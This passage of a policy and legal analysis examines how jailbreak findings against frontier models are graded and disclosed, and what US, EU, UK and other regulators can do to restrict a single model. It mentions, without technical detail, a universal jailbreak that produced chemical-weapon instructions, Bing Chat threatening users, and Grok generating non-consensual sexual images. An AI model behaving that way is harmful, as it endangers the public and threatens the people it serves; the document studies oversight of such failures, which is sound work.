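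Resilient Cyber warns against treating any such score as a measure of risk. Software security has used a severity score called CVSS for nearly two decades, and the article cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by that score alone worked no better than choosing at random. The score leaves out whether anybody is exploiting the flaw and what the affected system does. Similarly, a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent with access to a company's live systems.

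In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a similar framework, with four criteria scored from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the top score for capability gain means that the jailbroken model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

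### Developers grading their own faults

Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members, so the companies writing the scale also make the models it will be used on. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running their own system for scoring vulnerabilities. It favours an independent host, such as a scoring project at OWASP, a software security organisation, though its author helped to found that project.

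Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers have reason to understate severity. They like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, and a written record of a serious flaw might later help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper says he emailed one developer, SpaceXAI, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

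A developer can also dispute whether a finding is a jailbreak. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. That definition may be sensible, but the company could use it to say that nobody had jailbroken the model even after people had got it to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

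There are still reasons to let developers grade the findings. They have the logs, they can start at once, and they would suffer badly if they dismissed a flaw that somebody then used in an attack. Other possible graders have interests too. A rival may want the model off the market, and the Trump administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic when it judged Fable 5.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale but want outside checks on its use. Under their proposal, developers would publish their scoring rules, and a researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would count these decisions. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade the findings and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time.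 Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and might gain work from such a system. But the proposal has a good precedent in CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

### A rule for deciding whether to restrict

A severity grade does not determine what a government should do. A medium-severity jailbreak may justify a cheap fix but not an expensive shutdown. A simple rule from decision theory is to impose a restriction if the loss that officials can expect it to prevent, p × r × L, exceeds its cost, C. Here p is the chance that the finding is serious, L is the loss if it is, and r is the share of that loss that the restriction would avert.

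Suppose, using invented figures, that a serious finding would lead to losses of $2 billion. A full shutdown costs $100 million, mostly in work that customers can't do, and averts only half the loss, because some attackers already have what they wanted and others will switch to another model. A narrow fix, such as a new classifier, costs $10 million and averts 40% of it.

The shutdown beats doing nothing if p × 0.5 × $2 billion is more than $100 million, which is true when p is above 10%. The fix beats doing nothing when p is above 1.25%. Compared with the fix, the shutdown averts another 10% of the loss, or $200 million if the finding is serious, and costs another $90 million, so it is the better choice only when p is above 45%.

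An official who considers only the shutdown would order it at p = 20%, which is better than doing nothing but much worse than the fix. Officials should therefore list the milder measures before deciding whether the evidence is strong enough for the harshest one.

### What one more test is worth

Suppose officials put the probability p that a finding is serious at 13.6%, and they can run one more test, in which they give the same task to weaker models. Weaker models reproduce a serious finding 10% of the time and a minor one 90% of the time.

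Out of 1,000 such findings, 136 would be serious and 864 minor. Weaker models would reproduce about 14 of the serious ones and 778 of the minor ones. So if weaker models reproduce a finding, the chance that it is serious falls to about 14 in 792, or 1.7%. If they fail, 122 serious findings remain against 86 minor ones, and the chance rises to 59%. The table gives the expected net benefit of each measure, compared with doing nothing.

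| | p = 1.7% | p = 13.6% | p = 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow fix | $4 million | $99 million | $459 million |
| Full shutdown | −$83 million | $36 million | $486 million |

The fix is the best choice if officials don't test whether weaker models reproduce the finding. If they run the test, they keep the fix when weaker models reproduce the finding and order the shutdown otherwise. Averaged over both results, this plan is worth about $104.5 million, compared with $98.8 million for the fix alone, so the test is worth about $5.7 million.

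If officials could choose only between a shutdown and doing nothing, the same test would be worth about $66 million, mainly because it would save them from a needless shutdown in 79% of cases. Testing first is therefore most valuable to a government whose only tool is a drastic one.

The result also depends on how good the test is. Suppose the reported flaws were already so well known that weaker models would find them half the time, even if the technique could do much worse things elsewhere. A successful reproduction would then lower p only to 8%. Officials also shouldn't treat five weaker models as five independent tests, since the models may have learned about the same flaws from similar training data.

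### Where the rule runs out

Nobody knows p precisely, but officials usually only have to decide which side of a threshold it is on. In the example, someone who thinks p is 5% and someone who thinks it is 40% should both choose the fix. They need to settle their disagreement only if the plausible range includes one of the thresholds, 1.25% or 45%.

Better estimates would require a record of how many earlier findings turned out to be serious. For jailbreaks, the statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to publish could provide that record. No such record exists for a kind of harm that has never happened, and the absence of past harm can mislead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

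Officials can easily overlook the share r. If attackers can get nearly the same help from another model, r is small because a shutdown averts very little harm. With r at 5% in the example, the shutdown could at best break even, however certain officials were that the finding was serious. Comparing models therefore helps officials estimate r as well as p.

The rule treats a $2 billion loss as 20 times a $100 million cost, even if the loss is irreversible. A government can lift a shutdown but can't bring back people who died because an attack disabled a hospital, so officials may reasonably give irreversible losses extra weight. If they multiply L by ten, the shutdown beats doing nothing at p = 1% instead of 10%. But with a large enough guess for L, almost any suspicion would justify almost any restriction, so officials should have to explain where the figure came from. Shutdowns can also do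 lasting damage, for instance if customers never return or developers stop volunteering their models for testing.

Harm may also occur while officials wait for a test. Suppose the $2 billion loss would build up evenly over 100 days, and a measure can avert only losses that have not yet happened. Waiting with nothing in place costs about $1.3 million a day on average, so a delay of a little over four days cancels the whole value of the test. If the test takes more than about two days, officials do better to apply the fix immediately and test while the fix is in place, even though they may later have to pay for a shutdown too.

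### How much evidence should policy require?

Most of the published debate about standards of evidence is about industry-wide laws, but the arguments also apply to decisions about a single model. Casper and colleagues quote several people who want regulators to wait for better evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, saying the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors took a milder position in 2024, asking for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

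Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them receive money from the industry. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research while the harm continued. Governments that wait for evidence companies have no reason to produce may never get it.

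Their main proposal depends on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because such rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the United States had fully met only one, by having a government institute that studies AI risks.

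They also accuse Bommasani's group of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of the 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies, had industry ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. A reader should know this, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

In July 2025 Bommasani returned to the subject with 19 co-authors, and this time the article listed several such ties. The group acknowledges that industries have used calls for evidence as an excuse for inaction, and wants policy to help produce evidence faster. It recommends incentives for testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. Most of these recommendations are similar to those on Casper and colleagues' list.

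The two groups still disagree about how freely to impose such duties. Casper and colleagues defend rules that apply to any model above a certain training cost or amount of computing power. They argue that if the threshold is badly placed, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, which is a negligible burden. Bommasani's group calls these measures "fraught proxies" for risk and doesn't want policymakers to rely on them absolutely. Companies that fear lawsuits may also respond to paperwork requirements by writing less down. Casper and colleagues see this as a reason to make documentation compulsory, since a company that can choose will keep quiet.

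The decision rule explains why the two groups agree on so much. The evidence is strong enough when p exceeds C divided by r × L, so a measure with a small C needs much less evidence than one with a large C. C is small for an order that makes a developer hand over its logs and allow a comparison test, so officials can justify it on a weak suspicion. Both groups' principles would require considerably stronger evidence for an order that takes a model away from all its customers, because that order is both substantive and highly committal. Neither group would want officials to issue it before they had that evidence, unless the harm was likely to arrive within days.

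Later work considers who should assess the evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a role for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. NeurIPS would bring plenty of expertise, but Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence that members of the public and organisations submit to American regulators. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who bring evidence for a policy they already favour, from "honest brokers", who bring evidence that widens the choice of policies. In the Fable 5 dispute, both Anthropic and the administration were issue advocates. CAISI could perhaps have acted as an honest broker, but it had instructions not to publish.

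Bommasani's group also recommends "if-then" protocols, in which a government decides in advance how it will respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about whether a model will ever reach a dangerous level can still agree on what to do if it does. For jailbreaks, a protocol might require a fix within days if a finding gives attackers a large capability gain, and a suspension if the technique is also universal and already public. Anthropic's draft could supply the grades for such a protocol, but it does not specify what a government should do at each grade.

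## Legal powers to restrict a single model

Congress has never passed a law for taking a dangerous AI model off the market. In June 2026 American officials instead used export law, which Congress wrote mainly to control who can get goods and technology with military uses. The European Union has a procedure designed for AI models, while Britain would have to use powers written for other fields. The law officials use determines what they have to prove, whether the developer can respond before losing its customers, and whether a court can review the decision.

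### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department mostly controls exports with a list. If a company's product is on the list, the company checks whether it needs a licence for a given country. The department can also use an "is informed" letter to require a licence for something that isn't on the list.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b) against Anthropic. This rule, part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets the bureau tell a single company that specific exports need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will serve military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or embargoed countries such as Iran. It covers the intelligence and reconnaissance branches of those countries' armed forces, such as Russia's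 GRU, but not ordinary criminals. A jailbreak that helps a ransomware gang is therefore relevant only if it would also help an agency like the GRU.

The rule doesn't define "unacceptable", require a hearing or set an end date. The company can apply for a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. In practice the company has to persuade the department to withdraw the letter.

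The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the rule. Under § 4813(a)(15) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Commerce Secretary sets up ways to inform individual companies that they need a licence. The same section requires the Secretary to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments in carrying out the act, though a senior Commerce official later testified that this order had no interagency review. It also requires a process for assessing whether a comparable foreign product is so widely available that an American control would be ineffective. That assessment would have been useful here if Anthropic is right that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 can reproduce Amazon's findings.

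Lutnick also relied on § 4817(b)(1), according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. This provision lets the Secretary control "emerging and foundational" technologies, including through interim controls such as a letter to one company. But U.S. Code § 4817 applies those controls to technologies the government has identified through an interagency process. That process must consider foreign development of the technology and the effect of controls on American research, and it must include a public comment period.

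Four Members of Congress (2026) asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process. They cited § 4817(b)(2)(B) for the duty to give public notice, but that paragraph covers which countries and users the Secretary must consider. The duty to invite comments is in § 4817(a)(2)(C). Their question is still a good one, even though the government could answer that an interim control is useful because the full process takes time. The statute applies even interim controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". If nobody had identified the two models that way, Lutnick would have had to rely on § 744.22(b) alone.

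The letter's breadth is also a problem under that rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries and then restricted every foreign national, since most of them presumably pose little risk of this kind. The government might reply that a Chinese agency could use a front company in a country such as Norway, and that Anthropic had no reliable way to recognise one. That would justify covering many countries, but the rule refers to "specific" exports, and a restriction on all foreign nationals does not seem specific.

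The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Those letters named particular customers, and the department often followed them with public rules. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

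### The company's own staff

Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States through the deemed export rule. For example, if an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a Canadian citizen, US law can treat this as an export to Canada. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are US citizens or lawful permanent residents, wherever they were born.

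The argument for a deemed export is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees, because some of them work directly with the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anybody with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out that restricting these employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time, it could also make it harder for American developers to hire abroad.

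Customers had a similar problem with their own staff. An American company might have built Fable 5 into a programming tool that a foreign contractor uses without logging in to an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to look for these indirect connections, including automated agents that pass requests to the model. Even if Anthropic could have checked each account holder's nationality, it would have missed these users.

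### Whether remote use is an export

Lawyers disagree about whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreign customer's prompt over the internet. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

Export law applies most clearly to the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign staff and hardly any customers.

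A second possibility is that the model's answers are the exports. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some items for conducting cyberattacks are controlled. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user detailed instructions for building such an item, the answer might be an export, just as an email with the same instructions would be. This theory fits dangerous answers much better than it fits recipes or corrected spreadsheets. To justify a total ban, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not mention individual answers in his letter or specify which controlled items they might help produce.

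The broadest theory is that giving someone access to a model is itself an export. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer sets out the case for the government. The lawyer argues that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that they exist to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. It would be strange, on this argument, if the government could stop a company from mailing a disk to a foreign spy agency but not from letting the agency use the same program over the internet.

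Harvard Law Review argues that the existing rules nevertheless weigh against treating remote use of a model as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government could answer that customers can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the essay compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, which is also possible but laborious. The deemed-export rule exempts the runnable version despite that possibility.

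In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt.

Anthropic might also have claimed an exemption for software that is already widely available to the public. This argument is difficult to reconcile with the previous one, because it is hard to say that a company has published a model its customers never receive. A lawyer could still make both arguments in the alternative, but a judge would be unlikely to accept both.

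Another limit is that Congress has exempted "informational materials", such as books and films, from controls under its emergency economic powers law. According to the Harvard Law Review, export law lacks this limit. That appears to be a mistake, because § 4813(b) applies the emergency law's exemptions to export law, and § 4817(b)(4) repeats them for emerging technologies. It is also unclear whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

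### What a court could review

A company that loses its licence to sell something can usually ask an American court whether the agency's decision was arbitrary or lacked support in the evidence. Export controls are different because § 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts functions that officials exercise under the export control act from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on public comment and judicial review.

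An earlier export statute had a similar exemption, and ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded that this exemption made licensing decisions final and unreviewable.

Weak evidence is not by itself a ground for overturning an export control, so Anthropic could have lost in court even if it had proved that every rival model found the same flaws as Fable 5. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution, for example by punishing it for its speech, or that they acted *ultra vires*, meaning wholly outside the powers Congress gave them.

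The exemption in § 4821 also leaves in force the duties that the export control act itself imposes, including the public comment period for emerging technologies in § 4817. A company could argue that Lutnick ignored the comment period, but only through an *ultra vires* claim, which is much harder to win than an ordinary one.

The US Commerce Department restricted exports to Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, over human rights abuses in the region. The company sued under the export control act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the constitutional guarantee of due process, according to Justia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). Katsas (2022), writing for the court, said the company claimed on appeal that Commerce had broken "clear and mandatory" legal limits. MLex's *US appeals court rejects injunction in Changji Esquel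 Textile case* (2022) reports that the court refused to order the department to lift the restriction while the case continued.

This standard matters for the dispute about remote use. In an ordinary case, Anthropic would only need to show that its reading of "export" is the better one, but in an *ultra vires* case it would need to show that Commerce had violated a clear limit on its authority. Uncertainty about the law therefore helps the government.

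Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion argued that the order exceeded the export control act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5's output is informational material. Lutnick ended the licence requirement a week later, which left little for an injunction to block. A government that withdraws an order before a court rules on it can use the same doubtful power again.

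Section 4821 leaves in place a separate provision that entitles a company to a hearing before the department fines it. A company that defies the order therefore gets better procedural protection than one that obeys it, though few companies would risk prosecution to get a hearing.

### General rules since June

In November 2026 Commerce issued a general rule on remote access, but it concerns chips and data centres. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. BIS can also impose this requirement by an "is informed" letter, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, with comments open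 until 19 January 2027.

For frontier models, the new rule removes a control. The Biden administration had put the weights of some advanced models on the control list in January 2025. In 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind that rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Several accounts say that it rescinded the rule that year, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the formal repeal came with the November rule, which deleted the entry for model weights. The regulations therefore still contained an unenforced control on model weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June.

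The November rule is also relevant to the argument about remote use. To limit what Chinese companies can do with American chips over the internet, Commerce required a licence to ship the chips. It did not declare that using a distant computer is itself an export. A developer's lawyer would certainly cite the rule, but it doesn't settle how a court would treat Fable 5.

The rule doesn't specify how capable a model must be, or how weak its safeguards, before its developer should expect a letter. A few days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that the government should be able to block a frontier model that outside assessment showed to be unacceptably risky. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An export letter gives officials the power to block a model without the outside assessment or the protections.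 Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to supply the standards and the process.

### Pressure without an order

Officials don't always need a legal power to restrict a model. In July 2026, CNN's Gold reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

A request is quick, and it can be much milder than an export letter. The company can negotiate the terms, keep serving hospitals or banks that need the model, and end the arrangement when the problem is fixed. But officials do not have to show evidence or publish a reason, and courts have no formal decision to review. Customers who lose access may never learn that the government was involved.

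OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it knew what had happened to Anthropic in June, and a request is harder to refuse when it comes from an official who can shut down the product by letter. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress someone else's speech. To use this case, a developer would have to prove that the request was a threat and persuade a judge that limiting a model's release suppresses speech. It would also have to be willing to sue the White House, which may be the largest obstacle.

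Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, several leading companies police themselves, partly through outside evaluators. The accord gives the president no new power to withdraw a model, and a company that breaks its promise does not break the law. Officials could still cite a broken promise as a reason to send an export letter, but they would have to meet the same legal test. The accord may be more useful as a source of evidence, because officials deciding whether to act can ask for the findings of outside evaluators who have already studied the model.

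### The Pentagon's supply chain designation

The government can also stop buying from a developer. The Pentagon went further when it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026. Such a designation bars a supplier from certain government contracts and can require defence contractors to remove its products from their work, but it does not stop the supplier from selling to the public.

The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting a military system. Before using it, the department must assess the risk and find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, normally gives the supplier notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency can act first if it claims urgency. A supplier can challenge a decision under the second statute directly in the federal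 appeals court in Washington.

Anthropic's dispute therefore went to two courts. On 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures against the company. She found that Anthropic's open insistence on limits to the use of its product gave the Pentagon no good basis for inferring that the company might commit sabotage. The Pentagon's records also referred to Anthropic's hostile behaviour in the press. Lin concluded that the government had probably punished the company for its speech.

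On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its technology during a conflict than to Anthropic's financial losses, and did not decide whether the evidence was good enough. This ruling conflicts less with the other one than the outcomes suggest, because the other judge examined the reasons for the designation, while the appeals court mainly compared the harm to each side.

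Lin could examine those reasons because the export exemption in § 4821 does not apply to procurement. In June, while the litigation continued, Rozenshtein called the designation legally dubious and the export order at least plausible. The export order did far more immediate damage to Anthropic's customers, yet a court would have had less power to examine the evidence for it.

### The European Union

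The EU's AI Act sets out a series of steps that can end with a model's withdrawal. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the decisions, and its AI Office carries out most of the enforcement work.

Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a panel of independent scientists may issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission can then decide whether to investigate. It can also investigate without an alert.

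Article 91 lets the Commission demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must explain why it wants the information and set a deadline. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if this information is not enough or if the model may pose a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

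Under Article 93, the Commission may tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. To require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation. A withdrawal is a much harsher step, but it only has to be "necessary and appropriate". EU law also requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal anyway.

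The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101. The developer can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's settlement with Lutnick was similar in substance, but a European settlement would be based on a formal decision that a court could interpret.

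Developers also have a right to be heard. Article 94 applies a procedure from EU product safety law that normally gives a developer at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. The Commission must state its exact grounds and explain how to appeal. In an emergency it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible. By comparison, Anthropic says it had 90 minutes. The developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts. The Act does not require the Commission to publish its full reasons, so customers may know less than the developer.

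The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, and it made its first requests for information that month. Such requests do not restrict a model or imply that the Commission has found a fault. Nobody yet knows how long the procedure would take if officials believed that a model was about to be used in an attack.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no dedicated law for restricting a frontier model. If UK AISI found something alarming, it could tell the developer and brief ministers, but it could not order anyone to switch the model off.

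Ministers would have to find another law that fits. British export rules, like the American ones, let officials tell a company that an unlisted item needs a licence because of its likely military use. This power would help against a British developer, but not much against an American model running on American computers.

The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, and in an urgent case can require compliance after 24 hours. The company can appeal to a tribunal. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to make internet providers block a service that breaks the Online Safety Act 2023. But the act, as passed, mainly covers search engines, pornography and services where users share content with each other, so a model that writes malicious code for one user in private may fall outside it.

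None of these laws makes a regulator's powers depend on whether a model is dangerous. A regulator can act against a fairly harmless chatbot that misuses data, but may have no power over a model that helps people build weapons if it handles data properly. In an emergency, ministers would probably rely on the developer's cooperation first. Parliament can also legislate in a single day, as it did on 12 April 2025, when it passed a law to let the government take control of British Steel's operations. A law made that quickly would give the developer and Parliament very little chance to examine the evidence.

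### Urgent orders by other regulators

Regulators elsewhere have restricted AI services within days under ordinary laws on data and online content. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called the answer wholly unsatisfactory, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data immediately, and opened an investigation. It had used similar powers against ChatGPT in 2023.

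The Garante based its order on DeepSeek's privacy policy and the company's refusal to accept the law. It did not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The order did not restrict the model itself. DeepSeek had published the weights, so an Italian programmer could still download them and run a copy without sending any data to China.

Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it a day later, because people were using it to make sexual images of women and children without consent. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent notices to the companies responsible for Grok, and said their replies showed that they relied mainly on users to report abuse. The regulator restored access on 23 January, after the companies had added safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February and said it would block Grok again if the violations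 resumed.

These regulators had an easier job than Lutnick. The images were public and plainly harmful, and officials could check whether the fix worked by prompting Grok for another one. They did not need secret tests or an estimate of what a foreign intelligence service might do. Their speed is therefore a poor argument for acting just as fast on a disputed report about hacking. Their explanations are easier to imitate than their speed, since all three governments immediately told the public what the problem was.

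### The powers compared

| Power | Who decides | What officials must show | Is the developer heard first? | Are reasons published? | When it ends | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | Commerce Department | An "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use | Not required | Not required | When Commerce withdraws it | Courts, for constitutional violations or a clear excess of power |
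| US supply chain designation | Pentagon or another agency | A risk of sabotage or subversion | Under one statute, unless urgent | Not always | When the agency or a court lifts it | Federal courts |
| US request or voluntary accord | White House asks, company agrees | Nothing | Through negotiation | Not required | When either side abandons it | Courts, if the company can prove coercion |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Yes, unless urgent | The developer receives them; publication not required | When the Commission lifts it or a court annuls it | EU courts |
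| UK data protection notice | Information Commissioner | A breach of data protection law | Not always | Usually | On compliance, cancellation or a successful appeal | Tribunal |
| UK Online Safety Act block | A court, at Ofcom's request | A breach by a covered service and a risk of harm | Usually | Usually, in the judgment | When the court's order ends | Higher courts |
| Italian order against DeepSeek | Data protection authority | An apparent breach of data protection law | DeepSeek answered questions first | Yes | When the authority or a court lifts it | Italian courts |
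| Indonesian and Malaysian blocks on Grok | Communications ministry or regulator | Unlawful or harmful content | Malaysia sent notices first | Yes | Both ended after the companies promised or added safeguards | National courts |

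## What legislators can find out and do

American courts have little power to examine the evidence behind an order like the one of June 2026, so Congress is the main outside check on it. But in the days after the order, senior members, including Republicans, knew little more than the press had reported. Republican Senator Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee is responsible for AI policy, said on Monday 15 June that he was relying on news coverage because nobody had given him a detailed briefing, according to *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026), a Politico article reposted by Simple News Channel. The next day Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee, told reporters that he would withhold judgment until he had heard the reasoning, according to CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026).

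### Letters

Any member of Congress can write to a department. A letter puts questions on the record, but the department can usually ignore it.

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions about the order and asked for answers by 26 June. Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, notes that the signers were Sam Liccardo, who represents much of Silicon Valley; Ted Lieu, who leads a Democratic commission on AI; Jay Obernolte, a leading Republican voice on AI; and Scott Franklin, who had served on a House AI task force. Their questions fall into five groups.

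| Subject | What the members asked | What has become public since |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Which laws did Commerce use, did it follow the process for emerging technologies, and will it write a general rule? | Lutnick's order named two provisions, and a Commerce official later said it needed no interagency review |
| Evidence | What facts showed a risk of military-intelligence use, which tests supported them, and who ran the tests? | The same official pointed to CAISI, but Commerce has published no test results |
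| Comparison | Do other models have the same capability, and did Commerce judge them all by one standard? | Nothing from Commerce; Anthropic says weaker models reproduced the findings |
| Notice | When did the government first raise its concern, and did it give Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem? | Conflicting accounts from the two sides |
| Lifting the order | What would justify lifting it or granting a licence, how long would that take, and who decides? | Lutnick cited a new evaluation but gave no criteria |

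Commerce does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered in private. The members could learn part of the answer about legal authority from the press, since Bloomberg had published the order two days before they wrote. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises the two provisions named in the order. On 26 June, the members' deadline, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* comments that the letter did little to answer the deeper questions about using export controls. In his public statement withdrawing the rest of the order, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick mentioned the "diversion risks now presented" by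 the models but gave no criteria.

Some of the twelve questions could have been answered without revealing secrets. An official would have needed no more than an afternoon to find out when the government first contacted Anthropic and who had authority to lift the order. The facts behind the supposed military-intelligence risk may well have been classified, and the members offered to hear them in a classified roundtable.

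Five Democratic senators made this separation explicit in August. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their letter, printed in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), went to six officials, including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It contained nine requests. Several repeated the House members' questions, but the senators also wanted to know:

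- how a company can rebut the evidence against it or appeal
- how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fault the developer can fix and from a capability that is unacceptable in itself
- whether independent experts can take part in designing the tests
- how officials record changes they ask a developer to make informally, especially when they mention a possible export control

The last request matters most for later investigations. If an official asks for a change by telephone and keeps no note, a committee has no document to obtain.

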